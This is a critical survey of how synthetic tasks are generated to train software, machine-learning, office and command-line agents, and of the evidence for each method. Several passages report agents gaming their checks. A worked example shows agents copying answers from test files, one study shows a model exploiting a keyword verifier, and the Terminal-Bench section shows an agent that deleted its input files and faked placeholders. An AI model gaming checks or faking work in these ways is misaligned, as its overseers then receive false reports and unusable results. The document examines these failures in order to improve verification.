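Comparisons between entirely real and partly synthetic collections have produced conflicting results. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than the same kind of training on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real issues. Yang and colleagues had earlier found the reverse using about 500 rollouts from each, with scores of 28.2% for SWE-smith and 20.6% for SWE-Gym, but the two models ran in different agent programs. Most of SWE-smith consists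 of bugs written on request and mechanical code changes, so its average quality is a poor guide to the quality of the tasks its better methods produce.

The most consistent finding is that agents learn least from bugs a model writes on request. Yang and colleagues, Sonwane and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all found this with different models and prompts. Agents learned more from bugs made by rewriting, deleting or even randomly editing code. These methods have little in common except that the model doesn't choose what kind of mistake to make. The variety of the bugs therefore seems to explain the difference better than their naturalness, though none of these experiments separated the two.

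Accidental bugs may also become harder to obtain as models improve, as Sonwane and colleagues predicted. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated several of these methods with newer models. FeatAdd used 2.29 million tokens per task, compared with about 10,000 or fewer for requested bugs, and often produced no usable bug. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the bugs, the accidental ones were no longer the hardest to solve. Four newer models solved an average of 55% of them, compared with 59% of the requested bugs and 49% of the rewrites. The reported success rates are consistent with a set of only 29 FeatAdd tasks.

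Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 13,407 real fixes, reversed so that it learned to turn correct code into buggy code. Three experienced engineers then compared its bugs with real ones from the same projects and judged which they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the synthetic bug 61.2% of the time in the better of two versions. The engineers were probably judging how typical a bug looked, since a synthetic bug can't be more real than a real one. The researchers didn't train a repair agent on these bugs, so their value for training is unknown.

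### Work that a broken project cannot provide

All of these methods require a failing test, so they exclude most of the bugs that a project's tests would miss. In Flask, a popular web framework, 267 SWE-smith bugs together broke 89% of the existing tests, while 11 real issues broke 7%. Developers normally reject changes that break existing tests, so the bugs that reach users are mostly ones the tests didn't cover. *CyberForge* (2026) describes a generator of security flaws that instead requires every ordinary test to still pass and a specially designed input to trigger the flaw.

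The requests are also clearer than many real ones. A model that has seen the faulty code and a failing test can describe the problem precisely and supply code that reproduces it. A customer might write only that "exports look wrong since last week", and might be mistaken. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that the bug is defined by the change someone introduced rather than by a problem a user noticed. Recent projects therefore mix synthetic tasks with real ones.

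The agent also has few design decisions to make. Developers often have to decide what a program should do, which old behaviour they can change, and whether a feature is worth its complexity. In a repair task, the existing tests already define correct behaviour. Tasks made by removing a feature require the agent to build more, but the old version still defines success. Even in FeatAdd, the agent that makes the bug designs the new feature, and the agent in training only has to fix the bug. It could pass the old tests by deleting the new feature.

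SWE-smith also rejects any bug that makes the tests run for more than two minutes. This limit keeps training affordable but excludes many faults that appear only after hours of use or with large amounts of data. A single ordinary machine-learning experiment can take longer than two minutes.

### Shrinking machine-learning competitions

Machine-learning engineering involves preparing data, choosing a model, training it and improving the result. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, supplies realistic tasks with clear scores. But each attempt is slow because the agent has to train models to find out whether its ideas work.

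*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SandMLE, which generates new tasks from 60 competition tasks. The original tasks averaged about 4.09 million data samples each. The new ones have between 50 and 200, which cut the average time to run the agent's code from 196 seconds to 14.

This saves a lot of time because RL repeats the step so often. The researchers trained for 100 updates, using batches of 16 with four rollouts per task and up to 20 turns per rollout. If a batch means 16 tasks and every turn runs code once, one update needs up to 1,280 executions. These would take about 70 hours of computing time at the original speed and five at the new one.

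Simply keeping 150 rows of each original dataset would have been easier, but it would have changed the test set and made the old leaderboard scores meaningless. It would also have produced only 60 tasks. SandMLE instead builds new tasks in five steps:

1. A model describes the original problem without its subject, for example "sort images into 23 classes, some of them very rare".
2. It chooses a new subject and adds a difficulty such as blur or missing values.
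3. It invents a hidden rule that connects the data to the correct answers.
4. A second model writes a program that generates the data, applies the rule and tests several simple solutions. Their results help set the scores needed for bronze, silver and gold medals.
5. Two further models write the scoring program and the instructions.

In one seed task, competitors had to identify animals in photographs. SandMLE turned it into a task of classifying road damage seen from a moving vehicle, with 147 computer-drawn images. The blur increases from frame to frame, and the correct label depends on measurements such as contrast and the share of pixels on edges.

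The agent earns 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.3 for a valid submission. Beating the median threshold adds 0.1, bronze and silver add 0.2 each, and gold adds 0.1, for a maximum of 1.0. With this partial credit, rollouts can receive different rewards even when none wins gold, which gives GRPO something to learn from. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only formatting and gold, their largest model won medals in three of 22 test competitions, compared with six under partial credit.

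### Checking the small tasks

Of 1,200 planned tasks, 912 passed the checks. Most of the others failed because their programs didn't run or their medal thresholds were in the wrong order. The last check also required a dummy submission, typically random guesses, to score below gold, but not below silver or bronze. A task that awards silver or bronze for guessing could therefore have passed.

The researchers then tested whether the tasks separated strong models from weak ones. Four models attempted 64 tasks, and each model earned a point for every head-to-head win and half a point for a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92.9%, DeepSeek-V3 39.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.6% and GPT-4o-mini 25.5%, the order the researchers expected.

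This is good evidence that the scores aren't mostly noise, but weaker evidence about individual tasks, because a sample can rank four models correctly while containing many broken tasks. Most of the separation between the models came from Claude's large lead. A stricter check would compare models of similar ability, or measure how well each task's ranking agrees with the overall ranking.

### Transfer to full-size competitions

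Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models by RL on 848 of the small tasks, then tested them on MLE-bench-lite, which contains 22 full-size competitions. For comparison, they used SFT to train the same models on Claude's solutions to the 60 original tasks. The table converts their percentages into numbers of competitions.

| Model | Medals before training | Medals after SFT | Medals after RL on small tasks | Valid submissions before and after RL |
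| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 → 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 → 17 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 15 → 22 |

Every model improved, but the medal counts are small. The 8B model's reported 66.9% relative improvement amounts to two extra medals. With AIDE, a different agent program, the 30B model won three medals both before and after training.

A second benchmark, MLE-Dojo, has 62 tasks and scores each submission by its position on the human leaderboard. The 30B model's score rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with the benchmark's own agent program, but only from 26.0 to 28.7 with AIDE. With the benchmark's program, the share of valid submissions also rose, from 71.0% to 83.9%. If invalid submissions count as zero, a little over half of the gain with that program came from making valid submissions more often, and the rest from better solutions.

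The agent therefore learned skills from the small tasks that carried over to much larger datasets, including how to finish a task. It could not learn from them how to manage a dataset too big for memory, or how to decide whether a promising model is worth three hours of training. Each run of the agent's code was limited to 90 seconds during training, compared with four hours in the final tests. RL ignored any rollout that exceeded the limit, so the agent wasn't penalised for writing slow code.

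## Office work built from real documents: WorkGenesis

Office documents, unlike software projects, don't come with tests that can serve as a verifier. A published safety manual or a set of accounts supplies realistic facts, but someone still has to decide what an employee would do with it and what a good result would look like. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in September, in which a language model makes those decisions. An agent then does the work, and the model uses the result to find and fix faults in the task.

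### From an occupation to a task

WorkGenesis starts with O*NET, a US government database with short descriptions of hundreds of occupations and their duties. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also uses O*NET, reprints the list of duties for lawyers. The list includes duties that suggest work an agent could do with files, such as drafting and reviewing wills, leases and contracts, and duties that don't, such as representing clients in court. None of them comes with the facts of a case or a description of good work. O*NET can spread tasks across many occupations, but the details have to come from elsewhere.

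WorkGenesis gets them in seven steps:

1. A model reads the occupation's duties and searches the public web for documents that someone in that job might handle. It opens each candidate and rejects blank templates, marketing pages and anything it has already used for an earlier task. Two to four files are usually enough.
2. The model lists what the real files leave out and writes companion files to fill the gaps, such as a price list or a client's emails. These have to use the same names, dates and units as the real files.
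3. It writes the request as an ordinary message from a manager or client, then writes the rubric. A rubric has 42 criteria on average, each worth a set number of points. A few are penalties that subtract points.
4. A separate agent does the work. It can see the request and the files but not the rubric.
5. A judging model scores the result, one criterion at a time.
6. For each criterion that doesn't get full marks, a model decides what went wrong. It blames the agent if the requirement was fair and the agent missed it. It blames the rubric if the criterion contradicts the files, misreads the request or is too strict. It blames the task if the request and files don't fit together, for example if the request mentions figures that no file contains. It can blame more than one of them.
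7. The model repairs the faults in the rubric and the task. It can change the request, the rubric and the companion files, but not the real ones. The agent then does the work again.

WorkGenesis accepts a task once a round finds no faults in the task or its rubric. If it still traces a problem with the same criterion to either one after three rounds, it discards the task and starts again. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fills every role.

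WorkGenesis keeps its tasks from becoming too easy by determining why the agent missed a criterion. If it attributes the miss only to the agent, it leaves the criterion unchanged. Deleting every missed criterion would remove the hard parts of the work along with the faulty ones.

### A guard for a factory machine

In one of the paper's two example tasks, a mechanical engineer has to recommend a safety guard for a roll former, a machine that bends metal strip into shape. Three of the twelve files are real public booklets from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The other nine appear to be companions that the model wrote, including drawings, measurements, cost estimates and a log of hazards on the factory floor.

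The request is an email from a manufacturing manager who needs an Excel workbook for a design review. It has to compare three concepts: a fixed barrier (A), a hinged guard (B), and a rail with warning signs (C). The hinged guard has to be far enough from the moving parts for the machine to stop before a hand can reach them. The slowest of five stop tests took 0.42 seconds, and the site's rules add 0.10 seconds for the response:

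required distance in inches = 63 × (0.42 + 0.10) + 2.0 = 34.76.

Concept B fails because the layout leaves only 14.5 inches. It would also cost about $13,582, which is over the $10,000 limit. Concept C is cheap but leaves the hazards within reach. The correct recommendation is concept A, at about $8,878, provided it passes further safety checks.

The rubric has 40 criteria worth a total of 98 points, plus two penalties. Applying the distance formula correctly earns 4 points, and making the tables easy to use in a meeting earns 1. Claiming that the workbook proves compliance with OSHA rules loses 5. The pass mark is 91 points, which is the total for the 33 criteria marked as required.

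The task is detailed and plausible, but the real documents contribute little to it. The email describes the booklets as background, and the numbers needed for the decision come from the companion files. Real material matters much more in the paper's other example, where the agent has to cut a 220-second US National Park Service interview to a short video.

Zhu and colleagues print only the final version of both tasks, so readers can't see a fault being found and repaired. The accepted guard task still seems to have a fault. The email asks for a hazard analysis of four activities, but a required criterion also requires a fifth, the handling of sharp metal edges. A separate criterion about the same hazard is optional. The hazard log may mention sharp edges, and a careful agent could then work out that they belong in the analysis. An agent that did only what the email asked would lose three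 points.

### What zero defects means

In the first version of a task, WorkGenesis attributed an average of 1.66 missed criteria to faults in the rubric and 0.92 to faults in the task itself. After three rounds of repair, both averages were zero. Zhu and colleagues present this as evidence that the checking works, but WorkGenesis accepts only tasks with no known faults, so the averages for the final set had to be zero. The number of discarded tasks would be better evidence of how well the repairs worked, but the paper doesn't report it.

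WorkGenesis also checks for faults only in criteria that the agent failed. If a criterion is too lenient, or contains a mistake that the agent repeats, the agent passes and the criterion goes unchecked. Using one model in every role makes such shared mistakes more likely. *VerifierBench* found the same problem with models that tested their own verifiers.

A human audit would give a better estimate of the remaining faults. The generator that Pan and colleagues built also checks its rubrics against a reference solution and revises unreasonable criteria. The researchers inspected 100 of its finished tasks and judged 99.8% of the criteria valid, but found that 15 of the tasks couldn't be completed from the instruction and files provided. In five, the files were inconsistent with each other; one task mixed specifications for graphics processors with data on a different kind of chip used to mine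 Bitcoin. Zhu and colleagues report no comparable figures for WorkGenesis.

### Training on 20,000 tasks

Zhu and colleagues generated 20,000 tasks spread evenly over 65 occupations, including bookkeeping clerks, nurses and petroleum engineers. They collected one GLM-5.2 rollout per task and trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these rollouts with SFT to produce Fx-Work-35B.

The rubrics played a small part in this training. They helped expose faults in the requests and files, but SFT doesn't use a reward, and the paper doesn't mention filtering out low-scoring rollouts. Most of the faults WorkGenesis repaired were in the rubrics, so those repairs probably had little effect on what the model learned. Such repairs would matter much more in RL, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

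The team tested the model on three benchmarks of professional work:

- GDPval, from OpenAI, has a public set of 220 tasks written by experienced professionals. The agent has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a report or spreadsheet, often from reference files. Zhu and colleagues had two judging models score the work against a rubric. They also report an Elo rating, which is based on comparisons between different models' work on the same task.
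- APEX-Agents has 480 long tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Zhu and colleagues left out 28 banking tasks that depend on live data. Each criterion is pass/fail, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, with three attempts per task.
- JobBench covers work that professionals most want to hand over to AI. It has a main set and an easy set, and two judging models score the results against a rubric.

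The table compares Fx-Work-35B with the model before training, with GLM-5.2, and with Occamy-1.0, which is the same size.

| Model | GDPval rubric score | GDPval Elo | APEX-Agents | JobBench main | JobBench easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (before training) | 82.6 | 1053 | 13.4% | 15.0 | 56.0 |
| Occamy-1.0 | 79.5 | 1200 | 20.5% | 18.9 | 65.5 |
| Fx-Work-35B | 86.7 | 1352 | 25.2% | 25.2 | 70.1 |
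| GLM-5.2 | 90.3 | 1510 | 29.7% | 33.8 | 75.5 |

These are large gains. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 299 points means judges should prefer the trained model's work to the original's about 85% of the time. Fx-Work-35B beat every model of similar size in the comparison. It also beat a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on every measure except the GDPval rubric score.

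The researchers trained versions of the model on 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 tasks, and the Elo rating rose steadily with more data. The rubric score dipped slightly at 5,000, which they attribute to the model running out of turns on some tasks, and then rose. The fully trained model averaged 44.6 turns per task on GDPval, up from 24.5 for the original, and 89.2 on JobBench, up from 40.8.

### Better tasks or a better teacher

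Zhu and colleagues take the results as evidence that their tasks are close to real work. But the model learned from GLM-5.2's solutions as well as from the tasks, and GLM-5.2 is much better at all three benchmarks. Training closed 52% to 72% of the gap between the two models, depending on the measure. Imitating a stronger model could produce these gains even if the tasks were only moderately realistic.

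The harness may also have contributed, because the researchers collected GLM-5.2's rollouts in the same harness, Stirrup, that they used for all three benchmarks. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) shows how much such a match can matter. It compares a model trained on 8,000 rollouts from the Claude Code harness with one trained on 8,000 from another harness, OpenClaw. On a benchmark run in Claude Code, the Claude Code-trained model scored 24.2 and the OpenClaw-trained model 16.1. On a benchmark run in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw-trained model led by 6.2 points.

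The paper doesn't separate these causes by removing one part of WorkGenesis at a time, so the effect of each part is unknown. Such an experiment could train one model on tasks written without real files and another on tasks that hadn't been through the repair rounds. If both models imitated GLM-5.2 in Stirrup, a lower score would have to come from the change in the tasks.

Pan and colleagues did test the value of real files. Their generator starts with passages of web text, uses O*NET duties to find work that each passage suggests, and searches for public files that would support it. About 4,000 of 10,000 passages led to a task. The researchers rebuilt 1,000 tasks around files written by a model. They then used SFT to train two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on the original tasks and one on the rebuilt tasks.

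Training with generated files raised the model's GDPval score by 9.0 points, from 32.4 to 41.4, while training with real files raised it by 10.9 points, to 43.3. The 1.9-point difference is modest evidence in favour of real files, and it comes from a single training run with each kind of file.

Real files may have helped mainly by making the tasks longer. Claude Opus 4.5, the expert model that produced the solutions used for training, averaged 20.4 tool calls per task with real files and 8.0 with generated ones. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated layouts of real files and the more complicated connections between them. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* found that folders built from web material had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types as matching folders written by a model. It didn't test whether a model learned more from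 the web-based folders.

Pan and colleagues also found that the gains from imitation levelled off. SFT on about 3,000 of Claude's rollouts raised the small model's GDPval score from 32.4 to 45.3, but SFT on 4,000 raised it only to 45.5. When they kept the first 3,000 for SFT and used another 1,000 tasks for RL, in which the model attempts tasks itself, the score reached 51.0. Imitation therefore accounted for about 70% of the total gain.

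Much of what the model learned from Claude was persistence. Before training, it averaged 6.7 tool calls per GDPval task and almost never checked its finished work. After SFT, it averaged 39.0 calls and checked its work 92% of the time. These habits are useful for office work, but a model could probably learn many of them from invented documents too.

### Where else realism can come from

The public web is a skewed sample of office documents. Of the roughly 9,800 office files in Pan and colleagues' tasks, 51% are PDFs, 13% are spreadsheets and 4% are presentations. Organisations mostly publish finished documents, but their employees also work with drafts, internal emails and half-completed spreadsheets. WorkGenesis has to generate most of this private material, so the tasks that rely on it may be the least realistic.

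*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, used for a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage. The model's task generator, OfficeVerse, divides office work into 11 industries and 12 types of task, and builds each task around real public data. The developers measured which file formats professionals in each sector produce, then made their tasks ask for the same mix. This makes the set of tasks more representative as a whole, but it doesn't make any single request more realistic.

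OfficeVerse also discards tasks that contradict their own files, whereas WorkGenesis tries to repair them. Some OfficeVerse tasks leave out file names and scatter the evidence across a large project folder, so the agent has to find the relevant files itself. Solar Open 2 scored 16.6% on APEX-Agents, up from 2.4% for its predecessor. But the new model is more than twice as large, and most other parts of its training changed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from OfficeVerse.

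*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) starts with tasks from the GDPval benchmark that its system could run and adds a much larger generated set. It divides broad occupations into narrower ones, taking regional differences into account, and generates tasks for each. The tasks come with supporting documents and several versions of the request, some more specific than others.

The GDPval tasks are good examples of realistic requests because professionals wrote them, but using them as seeds makes a model's score on GDPval hard to interpret. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 50.0 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Unless the developers kept the GDPval-AA test tasks out of the seed set, the model had already trained on some of them. Even training on entirely new tasks could raise the score by teaching the model the benchmark's style.

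WorkGenesis may have a milder form of this problem. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* lists 19 GDPval tasks excluded from its tests. They come from 12 occupations, including private detectives and film editors, all of which are among WorkGenesis's 65. O*NET covers hundreds of occupations, so Zhu and colleagues probably chose theirs with GDPval in mind. Their tasks also resemble GDPval's in form, with a workplace request, reference files and a detailed rubric.

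Sharing occupations and a format is much less serious than sharing tasks, but it makes a check for overlap more important. Pan and colleagues found no GDPval files in their training set. On average, a GDPval request was also slightly less similar to the closest training request than to the closest other GDPval request (0.43 versus 0.46, where 1 means identical). Zhu and colleagues report no such check, so their APEX-Agents result is better evidence of transfer than their GDPval result. The model's success rate on APEX-Agents nearly doubled, even though only a few of the 65 occupations are close to investment banking, consulting or corporate law. The stronger teacher and the familiar harness could also explain part of that gain.

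## Command-line tasks: the quality of each task and the mix of the whole set

WorkGenesis repairs each office task for up to three rounds before accepting it. By contrast, in *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked little more than that each command-line environment would build. They released 14,600 generated tasks in June and relied on the bad ones having little effect during reinforcement learning. In July, Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026) reported in *NexForge* that a more varied set of tasks trained a better agent than a narrower set, even though its individual tasks were worse. Together, these results suggest that developers should shift some of their attention from the quality of each task to the mix of the whole set.

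In a command-line task, the agent types commands in a terminal to install software, search logs, run programs or configure a server. The usual test is Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 difficult tasks.

### Nine choices for each task

Tmax, the system that Ivison and colleagues built, makes each task from a combination of nine attributes.

| Attribute | Number of options | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
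| Domain | 9 | Security, debugging, data science |
| Type of skill | 4–7 per domain | Web security, testing |
| Specific skills | 20–40 per domain, with 3–5 drawn | Graph traversal, checking file integrity |
| Persona | 6–18 per domain | A biologist processing gene sequences |
| Programming language | 8 | Python, Rust, several at once |
| Task complexity | 4 | From a few commands to 30–60 |
| Command complexity | 3 | Shell commands alone, or with code and system services |
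| Material supplied | 7 | Text, an image, an audio file, a compiled program |
| Verifier | 5 | Exact text, a score above a threshold |

Even with the smallest number of options in every row, one domain allows more than 80,000 combinations before the specific skills are chosen. Gemini 3 Pro then turns a combination into an instruction, a set of files, an environment and tests. For example, "security", "Python" and a verifier with two collections of inputs might become a request to write a filter that blocks every malicious file in one folder and leaves every harmless file in another unchanged.

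The attributes control difficulty as well as variety. An image reconstruction task can require 95% similarity to the original, and raising that threshold makes the task harder. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, passed 42% of first attempts on a sample of 250 Tmax tasks, compared with 92% on Endless Terminals, an older collection. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign of useful difficulty. But Gemini 3 Flash failed all eight attempts at 47% of the Tmax tasks, and a pass rate can't show how many of those tasks were broken.

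### The case for skipping validation

Many generators have a strong model attempt every new task and discard those it can't solve. Ivison and colleagues argued that this filtering is unnecessary, because RL already discards any task whose rollouts all get the same reward.

They trained with DPPO, a variant of GRPO that ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the copy of the model producing rollouts and the copy being trained. Each training step needs eight tasks with 32 rollouts each. If all 32 rollouts of a task earn the same reward, the program replaces that group, so an impossible task wastes some computing but doesn't change the model. The task stays in the collection, which is useful if it was only too hard for a small model.

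When Ivison and colleagues trained a 9B model, every rollout failed in five to seven groups per step, or about 40% of the tasks drawn. At 32 rollouts per group, that is 160 to 224 wasted rollouts for every 256 used. But checking every task in advance would also have been wasteful. Over 500 steps, the run used 4,000 groups and discarded roughly 3,000 in which every rollout failed. Unless it also discarded many in which every rollout succeeded, it drew only about half the collection, and thousands of the checks would have been on tasks it never reached.

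Training took two to three days on eight H100 nodes. Renting the sandboxes, the isolated computers in which the agent works, would have cost about $3,150. In the November revision of the paper, all four model sizes improved on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model size | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| 4B | 16.5% | 25.1% |
| 9B | 21.0% | 33.0% |
| 27B | 42.7% | 44.9% |

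The June version compared Tmax with six other public collections by training the same 9B model on each. Training on Tmax raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 16.1% to 28.8%, while the other collections raised it to between 18.0% and 25.5%. The second-best result came from Endless Terminals, which has about 2,500 mostly easy tasks. It was 3.3 points below the Tmax result, and each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the benefit of Tmax's extra size, variety and difficulty may be small.

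The gains extended beyond Terminal-Bench, so the June model had evidently learned more than the quirks of its own tests. It improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and it gained 9 to 11 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, a 100-task set, when run in three agent programs it hadn't trained with.

### What the filter lets through

Discarding groups with identical rewards removes impossible and trivial tasks, but not tasks that the agent sometimes passes for the wrong reason.

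Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of five tasks. Tmax calculates advantages as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Task | What happens | Passes | Advantage of a pass | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install a package that no longer exists | Every rollout fails | 0 of 8 | – | Discarded |
| Create an empty folder | Every rollout succeeds | 8 of 8 | – | Discarded |
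| Fix a script that miscounts log entries | Three rollouts fix it | 3 of 8 | +0.625 | Kept, and the agent learns to fix the script |
| Recover a total from a damaged database | Nobody recovers it, but two rollouts find the answer in a test file and copy it | 2 of 8 | +0.75 | Kept, and the agent learns to look for test files |
| Convert prices to euros | All eight convert them correctly, but the verifier accepts only the four that happen to use two decimal places | 4 of 8 | +0.5 | Kept, and the agent is penalised for four correct answers |

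The filter keeps three tasks, but only one is sound. The copied answers also get the largest advantage, because their task has the lowest pass rate.

Without the copying, all eight rollouts on the database task would have failed and the filter would have discarded the task. Cheating makes the task look learnable, and this is more likely to happen with larger groups. If the agent copies the answer in 2% of rollouts, about half of all groups of 32 contain a copied answer, compared with 15% of groups of eight. Ivison and colleagues used groups of 32 because that size made training more stable. The filter discards the task once the agent copies the answer every time, but by then the agent has learned to copy.

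A stronger model's successful attempt wouldn't necessarily expose the flaw in this task either, since that model could also copy the answer. Someone has to check how the attempt passed, or try to pass without doing the work.

### How much error training can tolerate

A verifier that makes mistakes at random is much less dangerous than one the agent can exploit. *Checking the Checkers* describes the random case with a short formula:

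J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7. Right answers still earn more on average, so the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. When J is 0, the reward carries no information about which answers are right, and when J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average.

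Experiments broadly support this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested a small coding model with deliberately corrupted test results. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At J = 0.3, a severe level of error, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), corrupting up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, but corrupting 10% of individual rollouts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

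The formula assumes that the agent can't influence the errors. In one controlled experiment that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. The number of faulty tasks is therefore a poor measure of a collection's quality, because a few faults that the agent can exploit may matter more than many that it can't.

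### Checking the Tmax tasks after all

For the November revision, Ivison and colleagues had a model audit their original tasks. It flagged 76.4% for verifiers that were too weak and 10.9% for giving away the answer, and found no faults in only 7.7%. They repaired the collection, which left 13,565 tasks, and trained the 9B model again. It scored 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 27.3% with the original tasks, and 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, up from 59.8%.

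The original argument was partly right. In June, the model had gained 12.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from a collection in which, according to the audit, only about one task in thirteen was clean. A weak verifier can still reward good work most of the time, especially if the agent attempts the task as intended and doesn't find the verifier's weakness. But the repairs helped, so the tasks still needed checking even with the filter.

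A light inspection of the 9B model's Terminal-Bench runs after RL also found two clear attempts to cheat. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to read, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the summary by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Two cases are too few to show that the weak training verifiers caused this behaviour, but such verifiers would reward it.

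*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from checking. The team had a model examine the Tmax tasks for eight kinds of fault, and it found at least one in more than 60% of them. They removed these tasks, then had GPT-5.4 attempt the rest twice and dropped any it failed both times, which left about 3,500. For models from 2B to 27B, RL on the remaining tasks produced gains that were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than RL on the full collection.

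Yao and colleagues conclude that verifier quality matters more than the number or diversity of tasks. Their result is good evidence against simply adding more tasks, since they used less than 30% of the collection. It is weaker evidence about diversity, which they didn't vary separately. Some of the improvement may also have come from their penalty for repetitive loops, and the GPT-5.4 test removed tasks that were sound but very hard. The percentages may exaggerate the benefit because some of the original gains were small, such as the 2B model's 2.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June.

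### From a written requirement to a planned mix

Tmax spreads its tasks almost evenly across nine domains. NexForge instead tries to estimate which kinds of work are common and generate more of them. Its starting point is a paragraph describing the ability a developer wants. The paragraph for terminal work names fields such as system administration, security and data processing, and asks for results that a program could check. GPT-5.5 then does the planning and construction:

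1. A research agent searches the web for job descriptions, technical documents and examples of the work. From these it writes a profile, which is a set of weighted lists. The terminal profile has 24 types of task, 8 types of finished product, 20 kinds of software environment and 4 ways of obtaining materials. It also sets the mix of languages and difficulty levels.
2. Separately, the system collects scenarios, each describing a situation in which someone might need help. The scenarios leave out the type of task, so that they don't determine the mix. A filter removes near-duplicates.
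3. For each scenario, a model rules out options in the profile that don't fit. A program draws from the rest according to their weights. On average, only 4.4 of the 24 task types survive.
4. Agents find suitable repositories and documents, plan the task, and build a package containing the instruction, files and software. Automatic checks look for missing materials and leaked solutions.

NexForge drew "build and packaging" before looking for materials, and one resulting scenario uses pMARS, a simulator for a game in which small programs compete for control of a computer's memory. The agent has to compile a self-contained version of pMARS without internet access and run a match to show that it works. A generator that started from the pMARS code would probably have produced a bug-fixing task instead.

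The third step matters because most combinations make no sense. A judging model found that 81.0% of 2,000 plans matched their scenarios, compared with only 7.0% without the compatibility check. Tmax chooses skills and personas based on the domain, but it samples the material and the verifier independently and relies on Gemini to reconcile them.

NexForge's packages have no verifiers, so they can't be used for RL as they stand. Zhao and colleagues instead collected rollouts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, and trained smaller models on them with SFT. They removed malformed or very short rollouts but kept unfinished ones that seemed useful. With 3,600 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 22.5% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. With twelve times as many tasks (43,200), it reached 58.4%. As with WorkGenesis, much of the gain may be due to the quality of the teacher.

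### Worse tasks, better agent

To test whether the planned mix helped, Zhao and colleagues made three sets of 2,000 tasks. The first used the full method. The second kept the scenarios but dropped the profile, so the agents building each task chose what kind of work it would involve. The third kept the profile but replaced every scenario with the same neutral text. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on each set and ran each copy through Terminal-Bench 2.0 four times, which made 356 attempts per copy.

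| Training set | Software engineering tasks | Training tokens | Attempts passed | Mean score | Range over four runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 54.3% | 1.61 billion | 156 of 356 | 43.8% | 39.3–49.4% |
| No profile | 78.5% | 0.97 billion | 143 of 356 | 40.2% | 33.7–46.1% |
| No scenarios | 24.9% | 1.72 billion | 152 of 356 | 42.7% | 37.1–46.1% |

Without a profile, the generator defaulted to software engineering, and system administration fell from 11.8% of the tasks to 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues also inspected 100 packages by hand, rating each from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including clear instructions and complete materials. The set without scenarios had the lowest ratings, mainly because its tasks came with fewer materials. Yet the agent trained on it performed better than the agent trained on the set without a profile. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mix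 of tasks caused the difference, not the quality of individual packages.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The two agents differed by nine passes, or 2.5 points. If each agent's 356 attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.7 points. The agents' score ranges across the four runs also overlap heavily. Even the full method's 3.6-point lead over the set without a profile could easily be chance. Repeating the test four times also doesn't show how much retraining each model would change its score.

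The sets also provided different amounts of training. Both came from about 4,550 rollouts, but the set without a profile had 44% fewer tokens than the set without scenarios. With the same number of passes through the data, the model trained on the set without a profile received 313 updates, while the other model received 541. Less training could explain the lower score even if the mix had no effect.

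The low-rated tasks weren't very bad either. Most of the packages that Zhao and colleagues inspected scored at least 4 on every quality, and none scored below 3 on any, so the experiment compares good tasks with slightly less good ones. It can't show that a better mix makes up for broken tasks. It also doesn't test the effect of faulty rewards, because SFT on these rollouts used no rewards. In SFT, a task with a missing file may still be useful, because a capable teacher can demonstrate a sensible way to look for the file.

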